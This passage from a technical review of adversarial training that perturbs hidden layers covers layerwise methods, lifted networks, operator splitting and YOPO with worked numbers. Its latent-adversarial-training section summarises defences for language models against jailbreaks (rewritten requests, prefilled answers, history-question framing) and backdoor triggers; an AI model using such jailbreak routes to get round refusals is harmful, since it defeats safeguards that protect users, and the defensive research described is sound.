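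Layerwise training was mainly meant to improve accuracy on clean images, and it did. The accuracy of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 91.5% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2% to 71.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Layerwise training was less useful against attacks. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with the strongest FGSM attack tested, it reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for ordinary FGSM training.

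In a small two-layer network, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that FGSM training shrank the Jacobian's singular values in all directions, while layerwise training strongly shrank only the smaller ones. Keeping the largest ones large may preserve variation that helps classification, but it also lets an attacker change the output more with a small perturbation.

### Adversarial Noise Propagation

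Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, took the gradients from the current batch instead. Their method, ANP, starts each batch with no noise and repeats these steps k times:

1. Backpropagate the loss, update the weights and keep the gradient g_m at each layer m.
2. Update the noise at each layer by r_m ← (1 − η) r_m + (ε/k) · g_m/‖g_m‖.
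3. Run the same images forward again, adding r_m at layer m just before the activation function.

The coefficient η makes old noise fade. Each repetition adds a change of length ε/k, so the noise at a layer never exceeds ε. With k = 3, the network processes every batch three times, but each pass also trains the weights, so little computation is wasted. The training images stay clean, and the network runs without noise after training.

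To find out which layers matter, Liu and colleagues perturbed different layers while training VGG-16, a convolutional network without residual connections, on CIFAR-10, then attacked the trained networks with FGSM at 8/255. Robustness was highest when they perturbed only the first four layers. When they perturbed a single layer, robustness was lower the deeper that layer was. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had found that clean accuracy rose from 89.5% to 91.3% as they extended the perturbations from the first block of layers to all five blocks. Perturbing shallow layers may therefore matter more for robustness and perturbing deep layers more for clean accuracy, although the two experiments used different training methods.

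Liu and colleagues support their finding with a bound on how much the noise can change the output. Noise at an early layer passes through more weight matrices, so its term in the bound contains more factors. Those extra factors can make the term larger or smaller, depending on whether the matrices stretch or shrink the noise. Liu and colleagues say they don't know why perturbing deep layers reduces robustness.

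The table gives their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| ANP | 91.7% | 28.9% |
| PGD training | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| PGD training with ANP | 82.0% | 44.3% |
| TRADES | 83.2% | 47.6% |
| TRADES with ANP | 82.1% | 49.8% |

ANP alone kept almost all of the clean accuracy but was 12.5 points less robust than PGD training. It did better than PGD training under the CW attack (48.1% against 42.4%) and under an attack with only five gradient steps. But robust accuracy can be no higher than accuracy under the most successful attack, so the relevant figure for ANP is still 28.9%. FGSM training gave 8.1% accuracy under the PGD attack, which is a reason to distrust the FGSM results above, including the comparison of layers.

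Adding ANP to input-based training gained two to three points. This modest but more useful result suggests that hidden perturbations work better as a supplement than as a replacement. ANP also helped with non-adversarial damage such as blur and noise. Its average error there was about a quarter lower than with ordinary training, while PGD training hardly improved on ordinary training.

### Lifted networks

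ANP adds perturbations to an otherwise ordinary forward pass. A lifted network instead treats the hidden states as free variables and penalises them for departing from the forward pass. In the simplest version, the penalty is

U(z) = ½ Σ_k ‖z_k − f_k(W_{k−1} z_{k−1})‖²,

where z_k is the state at layer k, W_{k−1} contains the weights and f_k is the activation function. The penalty is zero only if every layer computes exactly what an ordinary network would. Zach (2025), in *Strengthening the Internal Adversarial Robustness in Lifted Neural Networks*, studies the training objective

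minimise over θ of max_z [L(z) − U(z)/β].

The adversary can change the state at every layer but pays for each departure, and a larger β makes departures cheaper.

Suppose a single output has a target of 1, a forward value of 0.8 and the loss ½(z − 1)². With β = 1/4, the adversary's best choice is z = 0.733, which increases the error from 0.2 to 0.267. If the forward value is 1, the adversary's best choice is also 1, so the perturbation is zero. The perturbations also vanish in a full network that fits its training data perfectly, because the loss gradient is zero. The training then has almost no effect on the weights.

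β also has an upper limit, beyond which the adversary can raise the objective without bound. The limit is 1 in the one-output example. It falls to 1/5 for a linear network with one hidden layer and output weights of norm 2, because a small hidden change produces a larger output change. To avoid both problems, Zach makes the adversary target a randomly chosen wrong label, so it still produces perturbations when the network fits the data.

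With 5,000 training images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, ordinary backpropagation reached 85.5% test accuracy and the best lifted variant reached 86.0%. The test images were clean, so this shows slightly better generalisation rather than resistance to attack. Zach had expected a larger benefit from robust hidden units. The basic min-max version took about five times as long as backpropagation per pass through the data.

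### Distortion in the deep layers

An input perturbation also disturbs the hidden layers, and ordinary adversarial training doesn't directly control how much. In *Towards Robust Training via Gradient-diversified Backpropagation* (WACV 2025), He, Luo and colleagues compared the features of clean and attacked images at different depths. PGD attacks disturbed the deep layers most. PGD training made the loss less sensitive to weight changes in the shallow layers but much more sensitive to weight changes in the deep ones. They concluded that excessive distortion during training leaves the deep layers poorly trained and open to attacks such as LAFEAT, which uses hidden features to choose an input change.

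The proposed remedy, SLIM, still perturbs only the input, but it changes the loss that PGD maximises. Each time it generates a training example, it picks a random hidden layer and one of three measures of how far that layer's features have moved from their clean values. It multiplies that measure by a random weight between −1 and 1 and adds the result to the usual loss. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without SLIM. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently.

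| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.6% | 38.1% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| PGD training with SLIM | 51.1% | 38.7% | 43.7% | 38.7% |
| TRADES | 49.7% | 45.3% | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| TRADES with SLIM | 51.4% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| MART | 55.0% | 41.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MART with SLIM | 55.3% | 42.1% | 44.5% | 42.1% |

SLIM improved accuracy by three to five points under LAFEAT but by less than one point under AutoAttack. Under the most successful attack, only TRADES gained substantially. The model trained with PGD and SLIM scores 12 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent improvement under PGD is not real robustness.

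The evidence that excessive distortion is the cause is also mixed. SLIM's random weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the extra term increases the distortion about as often as it reduces it. He, Luo and colleagues trained a network on images chosen to distort the features of its fourth and deepest stage, and its accuracy under LAFEAT rose from 38.1% to 39.7%. Variety in the training perturbations may matter more than their size in the deep layers.

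### Latent adversarial training of language models

In language models, hidden layers are easier to perturb with gradient methods than the input is. PGD works directly on hidden states because they are continuous, whereas a prompt consists of discrete tokens and can't be moved a small distance along a gradient as an image can. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs one or more hidden layers while training the model to give the right output despite the perturbation.

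In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used latent adversarial training (LAT) to try to remove failures that developers had not found, including trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. They were not trying to defend against someone who can edit hidden states. They first tested LAT on an ImageNet classifier, perturbing activations near the output. It gave better trade-offs between clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks than perturbing the input, which in most runs made the network more vulnerable to those attacks. In text classification, LAT's advantage over perturbing the word embeddings (the vectors representing input tokens) was only about 1%.

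In that work, the adversary maximised the loss. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead used an adversary that pushed the model towards a specific bad output, such as compliance with a harmful request. They perturbed only the prompt's hidden states, at four layers spaced through the network, each with its own L2 budget.

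Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent adversarial training (LAT) with adversarial training on the embeddings in Llama3-8B, an open language model, and compared it with ordinary refusal training. When another language model rewrote harmful requests to get around the model's refusals, the attack success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3%. When the attacker supplied the opening words of the answer, it fell from 13.5% to 6.8%. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and the training took nine times as much computation. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding perturbations. The researchers could still get harmful answers by presenting a request as a history question.

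LAT also helped to remove trojans (backdoors) from five language models without using their triggers. For one model's answers to triggered prompts, a reward model gave scores of −7.0 before treatment, −1.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.8 after the same training with LAT. Using LAT to remove dangerous knowledge was less secure. Retraining on only two examples restored an average of 60% of the lost performance with LAT and 75% without it.

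Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the computation LAT requires. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that an eight-step PGD attack accounts for about two-thirds of LAT's computation. They searched for perturbations on a smaller copy of the model, which had a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, and then applied them to the full model. They also trained only a small correction to the hidden states instead of all the weights. Together, these changes reduced computation per step by 29.6% but moderately reduced robustness. The correction worked better in early or middle layers than in late ones.

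*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) instead reduces the amount of data, using LAT on 66 statements about personality traits and no harmful requests. Earlier refusal training with LAT used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 benign ones. In a closely related method from *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to resist. Both methods rely on the hope that robustness on abstract traits carries over to harmful requests that are absent from the training data.

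### What does a hidden-layer budget mean?

A pixel budget of 8/255 means the same thing for every network, but a hidden-layer budget does not, because features have no natural scale. For example, the ReLU activation function keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying the weights and biases that feed into a ReLU layer by ten, and dividing the weights that lead out of it by ten, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the hidden state becomes ten times larger, so a perturbation of length 2 has only a tenth of its former effect. Training against a fixed hidden budget can therefore reduce the loss by enlarging the activations, without making the network any more robust to changes in its input.

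*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sets an L2 budget of 6.0 at the embedding and three later layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a budget of 2.0 at four depths in each of three language models. We can't tell which budget is stricter without knowing how large the activations are and how strongly the later layers respond to them.

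Sankaranarayanan and colleagues scaled each perturbation to its layer using the range of the gradients. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that adjusts for differences between neurons, but found no clear change in the results. They also kept the perturbed activations within the range of values in the current batch, but still found the size of a perturbation hard to interpret or to choose on principle. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their perturbation sizes by trying different values.

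Training can't simply learn the perturbation limits along with the network's weights. Zach considers a separate penalty weight for perturbing each unit of a lifted network. If training adjusts these penalty weights to lower the loss, they rise until the perturbations disappear, and if the adversary sets them, they fall to zero and the perturbations become unlimited. Choosing them therefore requires a separate criterion, such as accuracy on held-out data. Perturbation size also affects the comparison between layers in ANP. It used the same amount of noise in every layer, so the apparent importance of the shallow layers may partly reflect how large that noise was relative to each layer's activations.

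### Perturbations that match no input

The previous section showed that some changes to hidden states can't be produced by changing the input, and in a language model this is true of almost all of them. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so they produce isolated points in a continuous space of hidden states, and a PGD perturbation will almost always land between those points. Training then uses some of the model's capacity on states that will never occur, which could be one reason for lost accuracy on ordinary tasks.

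Casper and colleagues reply that this freedom makes the method useful. A search over inputs finds only the failures it can reach by changing its starting inputs. A trojan's trigger can be an arbitrary phrase that no search is likely to guess, but the hidden state it produces may lie close to that of a normal prompt. If the model behaves well throughout a region of hidden states that includes this one, it will also behave well when someone uses the trigger.

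The argument for perturbing hidden layers is strongest where harmful inputs are hard to find. For small pixel changes, PGD on the input already finds damaging perturbations, and ANP added only two to three points to training on them. Trojans and jailbreaks are harder to search for, and LAT has produced larger gains against them. But the hidden state that causes the failure still has to lie within the perturbation budget, and PGD has to find the harmful directions around it. Casper and colleagues implanted the same eight trojans in Llama-2 in two experiments with different training data. LAT removed them better than embedding perturbations in one experiment and worse in the other, and some settings of both methods entrenched the trojans.

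## How does a differential equation give a rule for perturbing every layer?

The methods in the previous section set the size of each hidden perturbation by trial and error, and a size that suits a 50-layer network may be wrong for a 100-layer one. *Layer-wise Adversarial Defense: An ODE Perspective* (2020) instead derives the perturbations from the differential equation. It adds a term proportional to the backpropagated gradient, so that the state drifts in a direction that raises the loss, and then discretises the new equation to get a perturbation for every layer. The discretisation uses operator splitting, which advances the terms of an equation one at a time. The paper proposes two training algorithms, each based on a different splitting scheme, and reports that both consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when added to strong forms of adversarial training.

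The equations and pseudocode below are a reconstruction from that description. Details such as the order of the substeps may differ from the original.

### Adding the costate to the dynamics

The backpropagated gradient at time t is the costate a(t), and adding it to the dynamics gives

dx/dt = f(x, t, θ(t)) + η(t) a(t)ᵀ,

where η(t) ≥ 0 sets the strength of the perturbation. The transpose turns the row vector a(t) into a column, like the state. With η = 0 this is the ordinary network.

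To first order, perturbations proportional to the gradient raise the loss the most when a single limit covers all the layers. Suppose an adversary can add r_k at every layer, with a limit on the sum of the squared lengths ‖r_k‖². To first order, the loss rises by the sum of the products a_k r_k, which is largest when each r_k is proportional to a_kᵀ. The largest perturbations are then at the layers where the loss is most sensitive. If the gradients at two layers have lengths 1 and 7 and the limit is 1, the proportional choice raises the loss by 7.07, while two perturbations of equal length raise it by 5.66.

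The lifted networks of the previous section follow the same rule. Their adversary's objective penalizes a departure of r_k from the forward pass by ‖r_k‖²/(2β), and setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives r_k = β a_kᵀ. In the one-output example with β = 1/4, the adversary moved the output from 0.8 to 0.733. That change of −0.067 is a quarter of −0.267, the loss gradient at the new point.

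Making perturbations proportional to the gradient also has drawbacks. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, the gradient with respect to the score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. An image with p = 0.99 therefore gets a perturbation 50 times smaller than a similar image with p = 0.5, even though a confident network can still be easy to fool. The L-infinity forms of FGSM and PGD avoid this by using only the sign of the gradient. Changing the batch size also changes the perturbations unless η changes with it, because training code usually averages the loss over a batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size.

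He and colleagues blame the excessive distortion of deep layers on generating perturbations only from a loss at the output. The costate also comes from a loss at the output, so a layerwise rule based on it could add to the distortion the rule is supposed to control.

### A term that depends on the future

Adding a term to the equation and then turning the result back into layers is a more general technique. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpolation between Residual and Non-Residual Networks*, added a damping term, −λx, which pulls the state towards zero. They solved the damped equation over one step with f held constant, then simplified the result to

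x_{k+1} = (1 − λ_k) x_k + f(x_k, θ_k),

where training chooses a separate λ_k ≥ 0 for each layer. With λ_k = 0 this is a residual layer, and with λ_k = 1 it is an ordinary layer with no skip connection.

Yang and colleagues base their argument for robustness on eigenvalues at an equilibrium, a point where the state stops moving. The logarithmic norm gives a more useful argument because it applies along the whole trajectory, and damping lowers it by exactly λ. On CIFAR-10, damping reduced the clean accuracy of a 110-layer ResNet from 93.6% to 92.3% and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 5.6% to 31.7% at a budget of 2/255. At 4/255, the damped network reached only 5.0%, so damping offers little protection at the usual budget of 8/255.

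The damping term depends only on the current state, so a solver can run the damped equation forward from the input. Guided image generation works the same way, with one term of an equation removing noise from an image and another steering the image towards the desired content. In *Accelerating Guided Diffusion Sampling with Splitting Numerical Methods* (2023), the steering term is a gradient evaluated at the current noisy image, and each algorithm makes a single pass from noise to picture.

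The costate term is different. Take two networks whose first layers are identical and whose last layers multiply the state by 2 and by −2, and let the loss be the output. At the same hidden state, the gradient is 2 in the first network and −2 in the second, so the perturbations point in opposite directions. To find the perturbation at time t, we have to know everything the network will do after t. The full problem is therefore a pair of equations with conditions at opposite ends:

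dx/dt = f(x, t, θ(t)) + η a(t)ᵀ, where x(0) is the input,

da/dt = −a(t) · ∂f/∂x, where a(T) is the loss gradient at x(T).

This is a boundary-value problem, and the guarantee that an ordinary initial-value problem has exactly one solution does not carry over. A case simple enough to solve by hand has f = 0, T = 1 and the loss ½x(1)². The costate is then constant and equal to x(1), so x(1) = x(0) + η x(1), or

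x(1) = x(0)/(1 − η).

With η = 0.5, the perturbation doubles the input. At η = 1, there is no solution unless the input is zero, and then there are infinitely many. Above 1, the formula gives an output with the opposite sign to the input, but this is no longer the adversary's best choice because the adversary can raise its objective without bound. The one-output lifted network has the same limit of 1.

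Instead of solving the coupled problem, a training algorithm can run the network without hidden perturbations, backpropagate to get the gradient at each layer, and run the network forward again with the perturbations given by these fixed gradients. In the example with η = 0.5, the first such sweep gives an output of 1.5 times the input. Repeating the sweep with the gradient at each new output gives 1.75 and then 1.875 times the input, approaching the true value of 2. One sweep produces only half of the full increase here, and smaller steps in depth would not reduce the shortfall.

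Freezing the gradients also turns the problem back into an ordinary initial-value problem with a known source term. Results about the accuracy of splitting apply to this simpler problem.

### Two ways to split a step

Suppose an equation has the form dx/dt = F(x) + G(x), and each part is easier to solve alone than the two together. Lie-Trotter splitting advances the state by a time step h using only F, then advances the result by h using only G. Strang-Marchuk splitting is symmetric, with half a step using one part, a full step using the other, and another half step using the first. *New optimization algorithms for neural network training using operator splitting techniques* (2019) traces the symmetric scheme to work that Strang and Marchuk each published in 1968. When both parts are solved exactly, halving h roughly halves the total error of Lie-Trotter, which is first-order accurate, and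 quarters that of Strang-Marchuk, which is second-order accurate.

The error arises because the order of the parts matters. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, include a proof that one Lie-Trotter step, with F first, differs from the exact solution by

(h²/2) (F′G − G′F) + terms of order h³,

where F′ and G′ are Jacobians. The expression in brackets is the commutator. If it is zero everywhere, the two parts can act in either order with the same result, and splitting causes no error. In the symmetric scheme, the h² terms from the two halves cancel, leaving an error of order h³ per step.

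Matrices make this easy to check. Let F(x) = Ax and G(x) = Bx, with

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [1, 0]].

Under A, the first coordinate grows at a rate equal to the second. Under B, the second grows at a rate equal to the first. The commutator AB − BA is [[1, 0], [0, −1]]. With h = 0.1, the matrices that advance the state by one step are

- exact: [[1.00500, 0.10017], [0.10017, 1.00500]]
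- Lie-Trotter, with A first: [[1, 0.1], [0.1, 1.01]]
- Strang-Marchuk, with A in the half-steps: [[1.005, 0.10025], [0.1, 1.005]]

The largest error in any entry is about 0.005 for Lie-Trotter, which agrees with h²/2 times the commutator, and about 0.0002 for Strang-Marchuk. The next table shows the largest error in any entry after one unit of time.

| Step size h | Number of steps | Lie-Trotter | Strang-Marchuk |
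|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.059 | 0.0021 |

For the adversarial equation, let F be the perturbation η g, with the gradient g held fixed during the step, and let G be the layer dynamics f. Since F is constant, F′ = 0 and the commutator is −η J g, where J is the Jacobian of f. The commutator reflects the effect of when the perturbation is added. In the continuous equation, the perturbation enters gradually, so on average the layer acts on it for half a step. Lie-Trotter inserts the whole perturbation at the start, so the layer acts on all of it for a full step. Strang-Marchuk inserts half at the start and half at the end, which gives the same average as the continuous equation.

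### The schemes as training algorithms

In the following algorithm, g_k is the gradient of the loss at layer k, η_k is the strength of the perturbation there, and N is the number of layers. The first line applies an ordinary adversarial attack to the input, because the paper combines its method with existing adversarial training.

```
LIE-TROTTER, one training batch (reconstruction)

x_0 ← input + PGD perturbation
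for k = 0 to N−1:                      # run without hidden perturbations
    x_{k+1} ← x_k + h · f(x_k, θ_k)
backpropagate the loss to get g_0, ..., g_N

z_0 ← x_0
for k = 0 to N−1:                      # run with hidden perturbations
    p ← z_k + h · η_k · g_k            # perturbation only
    z_{k+1} ← p + h · f(p, θ_k)        # layer only
update θ to lower the loss at z_N, holding every g_k fixed
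```

The Strang-Marchuk version replaces only the second loop.

```
STRANG-MARCHUK, second loop (reconstruction)

for k = 0 to N−1:
    p ← z_k + (h/2) · η_k · g_k
    q ← p + h · f(p, θ_k)
    z_{k+1} ← q + (h/2) · η_{k+1} · g_{k+1}
```

Ordinary adversarial training on inputs is a special case of the Lie-Trotter loop. Without the PGD line, and with every η_k except η_0 set to zero, the only perturbation is h η_0 g_0, added to the input. Choosing η_0 to give this perturbation a fixed length produces a single-step L2 attack. Replacing g_0 by ε times its sign produces FGSM, the single-step counterpart of PGD.

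The special case of perturbing only the input is less natural in continuous time. A bounded perturbation that acts only during the first step changes the state by an amount proportional to h, which vanishes as the steps shrink. To keep an input change of size ε, η_0 has to grow like 1/h, which amounts to an impulse at time zero. It is simpler to treat the input attack as a change to the initial state x(0) and use η(t) only for later perturbations, as the pseudocode does.

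The Lie-Trotter and Strang-Marchuk algorithms differ only at the input, where Strang-Marchuk halves the perturbation, and after the last layer, where it adds a half-perturbation. Between layers, Strang-Marchuk applies one half-perturbation at the end of a layer and another at the start of the next. Both use the same gradient and nothing happens between them, so they add up to the full perturbation that Lie-Trotter applies there.

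The two-layer ResNet for dx/dt = −x/2 shows how much the input and output can matter. With h = 1, an input of 2 and the output as the loss, the gradients at the input, hidden state and output are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This example uses η = 0.1 at every layer and omits the PGD attack.

- Under Lie-Trotter, the perturbations are 0.025 at the input and 0.05 after the first layer. They raise the output from 0.5 to 0.531.
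- Under Strang-Marchuk, they are 0.0125, 0.05 and 0.05, the last one after the second layer. They raise the output to 0.578.

The output rises by 0.086 in the continuous equation, 0.078 with Strang-Marchuk and 0.031 with Lie-Trotter, so Strang-Marchuk is much closer to the continuous equation. But 0.05 of the 0.078 comes from the perturbation after the last layer. No residual layer processes that perturbation, so it mainly trains the classifier applied to the final state.

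Strang-Marchuk splitting could instead put the perturbation between the two halves of each layer. This would need two evaluations of f per layer and would change the network as well as the training.

### Why each perturbation must shrink with the step

Both algorithms multiply each perturbation by h so that the total effect doesn't grow without limit as the steps become smaller. Suppose a network has 100 layers that pass a displacement on unchanged, and a perturbation of size ε is added at each layer, always in the same direction. The output moves by 100ε. With 1,000 layers it would move by 1,000ε. Multiplying by h reduces each perturbation to ε/100 in the 100-layer network and ε/1,000 in the 1,000-layer network, so the output moves by ε in both.

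| Size of each perturbation, with N layers | Total for N = 100 | Total for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 100ε | 1,000ε |
| ε/√N | 10ε | 32ε |
| ε/N | ε | ε |
| ε/N² | 0.01ε | 0.001ε |

Only the third rule has a finite, nonzero limit. This follows from the variation-of-constants formula, in which the effect of hidden perturbations is the integral of Φ(T, s) u(s). A network with perturbations r_k = h u(t_k) approximates this integral with a sum of N terms, each containing a factor of h. Without that factor, the sum grows like 1/h.

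Layerwise perturbations need scaling even when the dynamics are contracting. If 100 Euler layers approximate dx/dt = −x over one unit of time, each layer multiplies a displacement by 0.99. Perturbations of size ε in the same direction at every layer still add up to about 63ε, and ten times as many layers would give about ten times as much.

Perturbations that follow the loss gradient are especially likely to add up. If the layers pass displacements on unchanged, the gradient is the same at every depth, and the perturbations are exactly parallel. Random perturbations partly cancel, so they need to be scaled by the square root of h instead.

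*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) also accounts for this build-up. Its min-max objective has a gradient-based perturbation δ_k at each layer in a chosen set, and the paper tracks their combined effect forward through the network as an "accumulated" perturbation. The analysis requires finite Hessians (matrices of second derivatives), which control how far the true effect can differ from a linear estimate. Even if every δ_k is small, their total may be too large for a linear estimate to be accurate, particularly in a deep network with no factor of h.

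Dividing the perturbation size by the number of layers makes sense when extra layers split the same total time into smaller steps. In an ordinary ResNet, each layer has its own weights and usually a step of 1. Going from 55 to 110 layers therefore extends the total time rather than halving the steps, so the total perturbation may reasonably grow. We could use the scaling across ResNets of different depths only if we also scaled down each layer's correction to the state in the same way.

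The differential equation also doesn't solve the problem of units. Skip connections help a little, because x_k and f(x_k, θ_k) must be on the same scale to be added, so one value of η has a consistent meaning between two resizing layers. But making the hidden states ten times larger without changing the outputs, as in the ReLU example of the previous section, also makes the gradients ten times smaller. If η stays the same, the perturbations become ten times smaller too, which makes them 100 times smaller relative to the states, compared with ten times under a fixed budget. Training can therefore weaken the perturbations even more easily when they are proportional to the gradient.

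### Does higher order matter when h = 1?

The order of a splitting scheme describes how quickly its error falls as h becomes small, but most ResNets have h = 1. In the matrix example, Strang-Marchuk is about 30 times as accurate as Lie-Trotter for a single step of 0.1, but only about three times as accurate for a step of 1. Since h is partly a convention, a more informative quantity is h times the norm of the Jacobian, which measures how much one layer can change a displacement. When this product is small, the schemes give nearly the same result, and when it is large, the higher-order scheme is not guaranteed to be more accurate.

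Two other errors would remain even with small steps. The first arises because a residual layer takes an Euler step, while the proof by Lu and colleagues assumes exact solutions for both parts. Without the perturbations, both algorithms reduce to Euler's method, which has an error of order h² per step regardless of the splitting. This error doesn't appear in the matrix example because A² and B² are both zero, which makes an Euler step exact for each part. The second error comes from holding the gradients fixed and, as the f = 0 example showed, doesn't depend on the step size.

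Following the differential equation more accurately may not improve adversarial training. In guided image generation, the user wants the equation's solution, and a more accurate solver can reach it in fewer steps. In adversarial training, however, the attacker targets the discrete network, so a perturbation that closely follows the equation is useful only if it also trains that network well.

The strongest evidence that the splitting order might matter comes from a different kind of network, the transformer, which is the usual architecture for language models. In each transformer layer, self-attention combines information from different positions in a text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Lu and colleagues interpreted this sequence as Lie-Trotter splitting with Euler steps. They rearranged it in the Strang-Marchuk pattern, with half a feed-forward step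 on either side of the attention, and called the result the Macaron Net.

Each of the two feed-forward networks was half as wide as the original, so the number of parameters stayed the same. On English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.3 to 28.9 for the base model and from 28.4 to 30.2 for the large one. For language-understanding models trained on the same data, the average score on eight tasks rose from 77.4 to 79.7.

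These are clear gains in accuracy, but the splitting theory may not explain them. The two feed-forward networks in a Macaron layer have separate weights, so they aren't two halves of the same step, and each is applied as an Euler step. Lu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the language results, which is that more feed-forward parts can work better when the numbers of parameters and attention parts are fixed. They did not test robustness.

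In the reconstructed version of layerwise adversarial training, the Strang-Marchuk algorithm differs from the Lie-Trotter algorithm only in halving the first perturbation and adding half a perturbation after the last layer. A simple experiment could test each change separately to show whether any advantage comes from the weaker perturbation at the input or the extra one at the output. Neither explanation would require an argument about numerical order.

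### Gains and cost

The main empirical claim of *Layer-wise Adversarial Defense* is that hidden perturbations add robustness to networks that already receive strong adversarial training. These networks are harder to improve on than ordinarily trained ones. The claim agrees with the modest gains that Adversarial Noise Propagation brought to PGD training and TRADES. A gain of that size is plausible, but it could disappear under a better attack, as most of SLIM's improvement on PGD training did. The claim of consistent improvement therefore supports layerwise training as a possible supplement to adversarial training, but doesn't establish that the differential equation causes the benefit.

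The extra computation should be modest. Ten-step PGD training needs ten pairs of forward and backward passes to find the input perturbation and one more pair to update the weights. The reconstructed algorithms add a twelfth pair to get the hidden gradients, an increase of about 9%. They could avoid this by reusing the hidden gradients from the last PGD step, which would be slightly out of date. They also have to store a gradient for every layer until the second forward run, which takes about as much memory as the hidden states. Repeating the sweep to get closer to the coupled solution would add another pair of passes each time.

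A fair test would give plain PGD training the same extra computation, for example as an eleventh attack step. It would also include a method that perturbs hidden layers by the same total amount without using an ODE, such as Adversarial Noise Propagation.

Later work on deep equilibrium models, which are a related kind of model, supports the idea that input attacks leave the intermediate states poorly controlled. A deep equilibrium model applies one layer repeatedly until the state stops changing, then predicts from the final state. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, treated the repeated updates as a trajectory. They found that ordinary adversarial training does too little to regulate the intermediate states, and that predictions from those states tend to have high entropy, meaning the probability is spread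 over many classes.

Yang and colleagues repeatedly adjust the input while the state evolves to lower the entropy of the predictions, rather than adding a gradient to the hidden state. During adversarial training, they also compute the loss from randomly chosen intermediate states. They report that these changes substantially increased robustness, beyond that of strong conventional networks. An attack that ignores the input adjustments may make such a model appear more robust than it is. Computing the loss from intermediate states is easier to carry over to a ResNet, because it trains the network to make good predictions partway through and needs neither a hidden perturbation budget nor a splitting scheme.

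## Why can much of the search for an input attack be confined to the first layer?

Ten-step PGD training uses ten of its eleven full passes (each a forward and a backward run through the whole network) to find the input perturbation. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) drew on optimal control, the theory of steering a dynamical system to minimise an objective, to look for a search that needs less computation. Their algorithm, YOPO, takes most of its attack steps in the first layer alone and makes a full pass only occasionally.

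### A game between weights and initial states

If the network is a dynamical system, the input is its initial state and the weights steer it. Adversarial training is then a game between two players with opposite aims. One player chooses the weights θ_0, …, θ_{N−1} to lower the final loss. The other, the adversary, shifts the initial state of each image i by δ_i to raise it. Write φ_k(x, θ_k) for everything that layer k does, so that φ_k(x, θ_k) = x + f(x, θ_k) in a ResNet. For a batch of B images, the game is

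minimise over θ the maximum over ‖δ_i‖_∞ ≤ ε of (1/B) Σ_i L_i(x_{i,N}),

where x_{i,0} is the attacked input and x_{i,k+1} = φ_k(x_{i,k}, θ_k). Zhang and colleagues call this a differential game, although it runs in discrete layers. The order of play favours the adversary. The first player has to commit to one set of weights for all images, and the adversary then chooses a separate δ_i for each image with those weights in view.

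### Pontryagin's maximum principle

Control problems are hard because a choice at one step affects every later step. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical theorem of control theory, breaks the problem into one small problem per step, which the costate (the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state) links together. Without weight regularisation, the quantity to optimise at layer k is the Hamiltonian

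H_k(x, p, θ) = p · φ_k(x, θ).

Here p is the negative costate divided by B, so it points in the direction that lowers the loss. The Hamiltonian is large when the layer moves the state far in that direction. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the theorem, optimal weights and perturbations satisfy four conditions.

1. The states obey x_{k+1} = ∂H_k/∂p, which is φ_k(x_k, θ_k), starting from the attacked input.
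2. The costates obey p_k = ∂H_k/∂x, starting from p_N = −∇L/B at the output.
3. At every layer, the weights maximise the sum of H_k over the images, with the states and costates held fixed.
4. Each δ_i minimises H_0(x_i + δ_i, p_{i,1}, θ_0) within the budget, where x_i is the clean image.

The first two conditions are the forward pass and backpropagation. Taking a gradient step towards satisfying the third gives ordinary gradient descent on the weights. The fourth contains only the first layer's function and weights. The later layers affect the adversary's choice only through p_1, which describes how the loss responds to the first layer's output.

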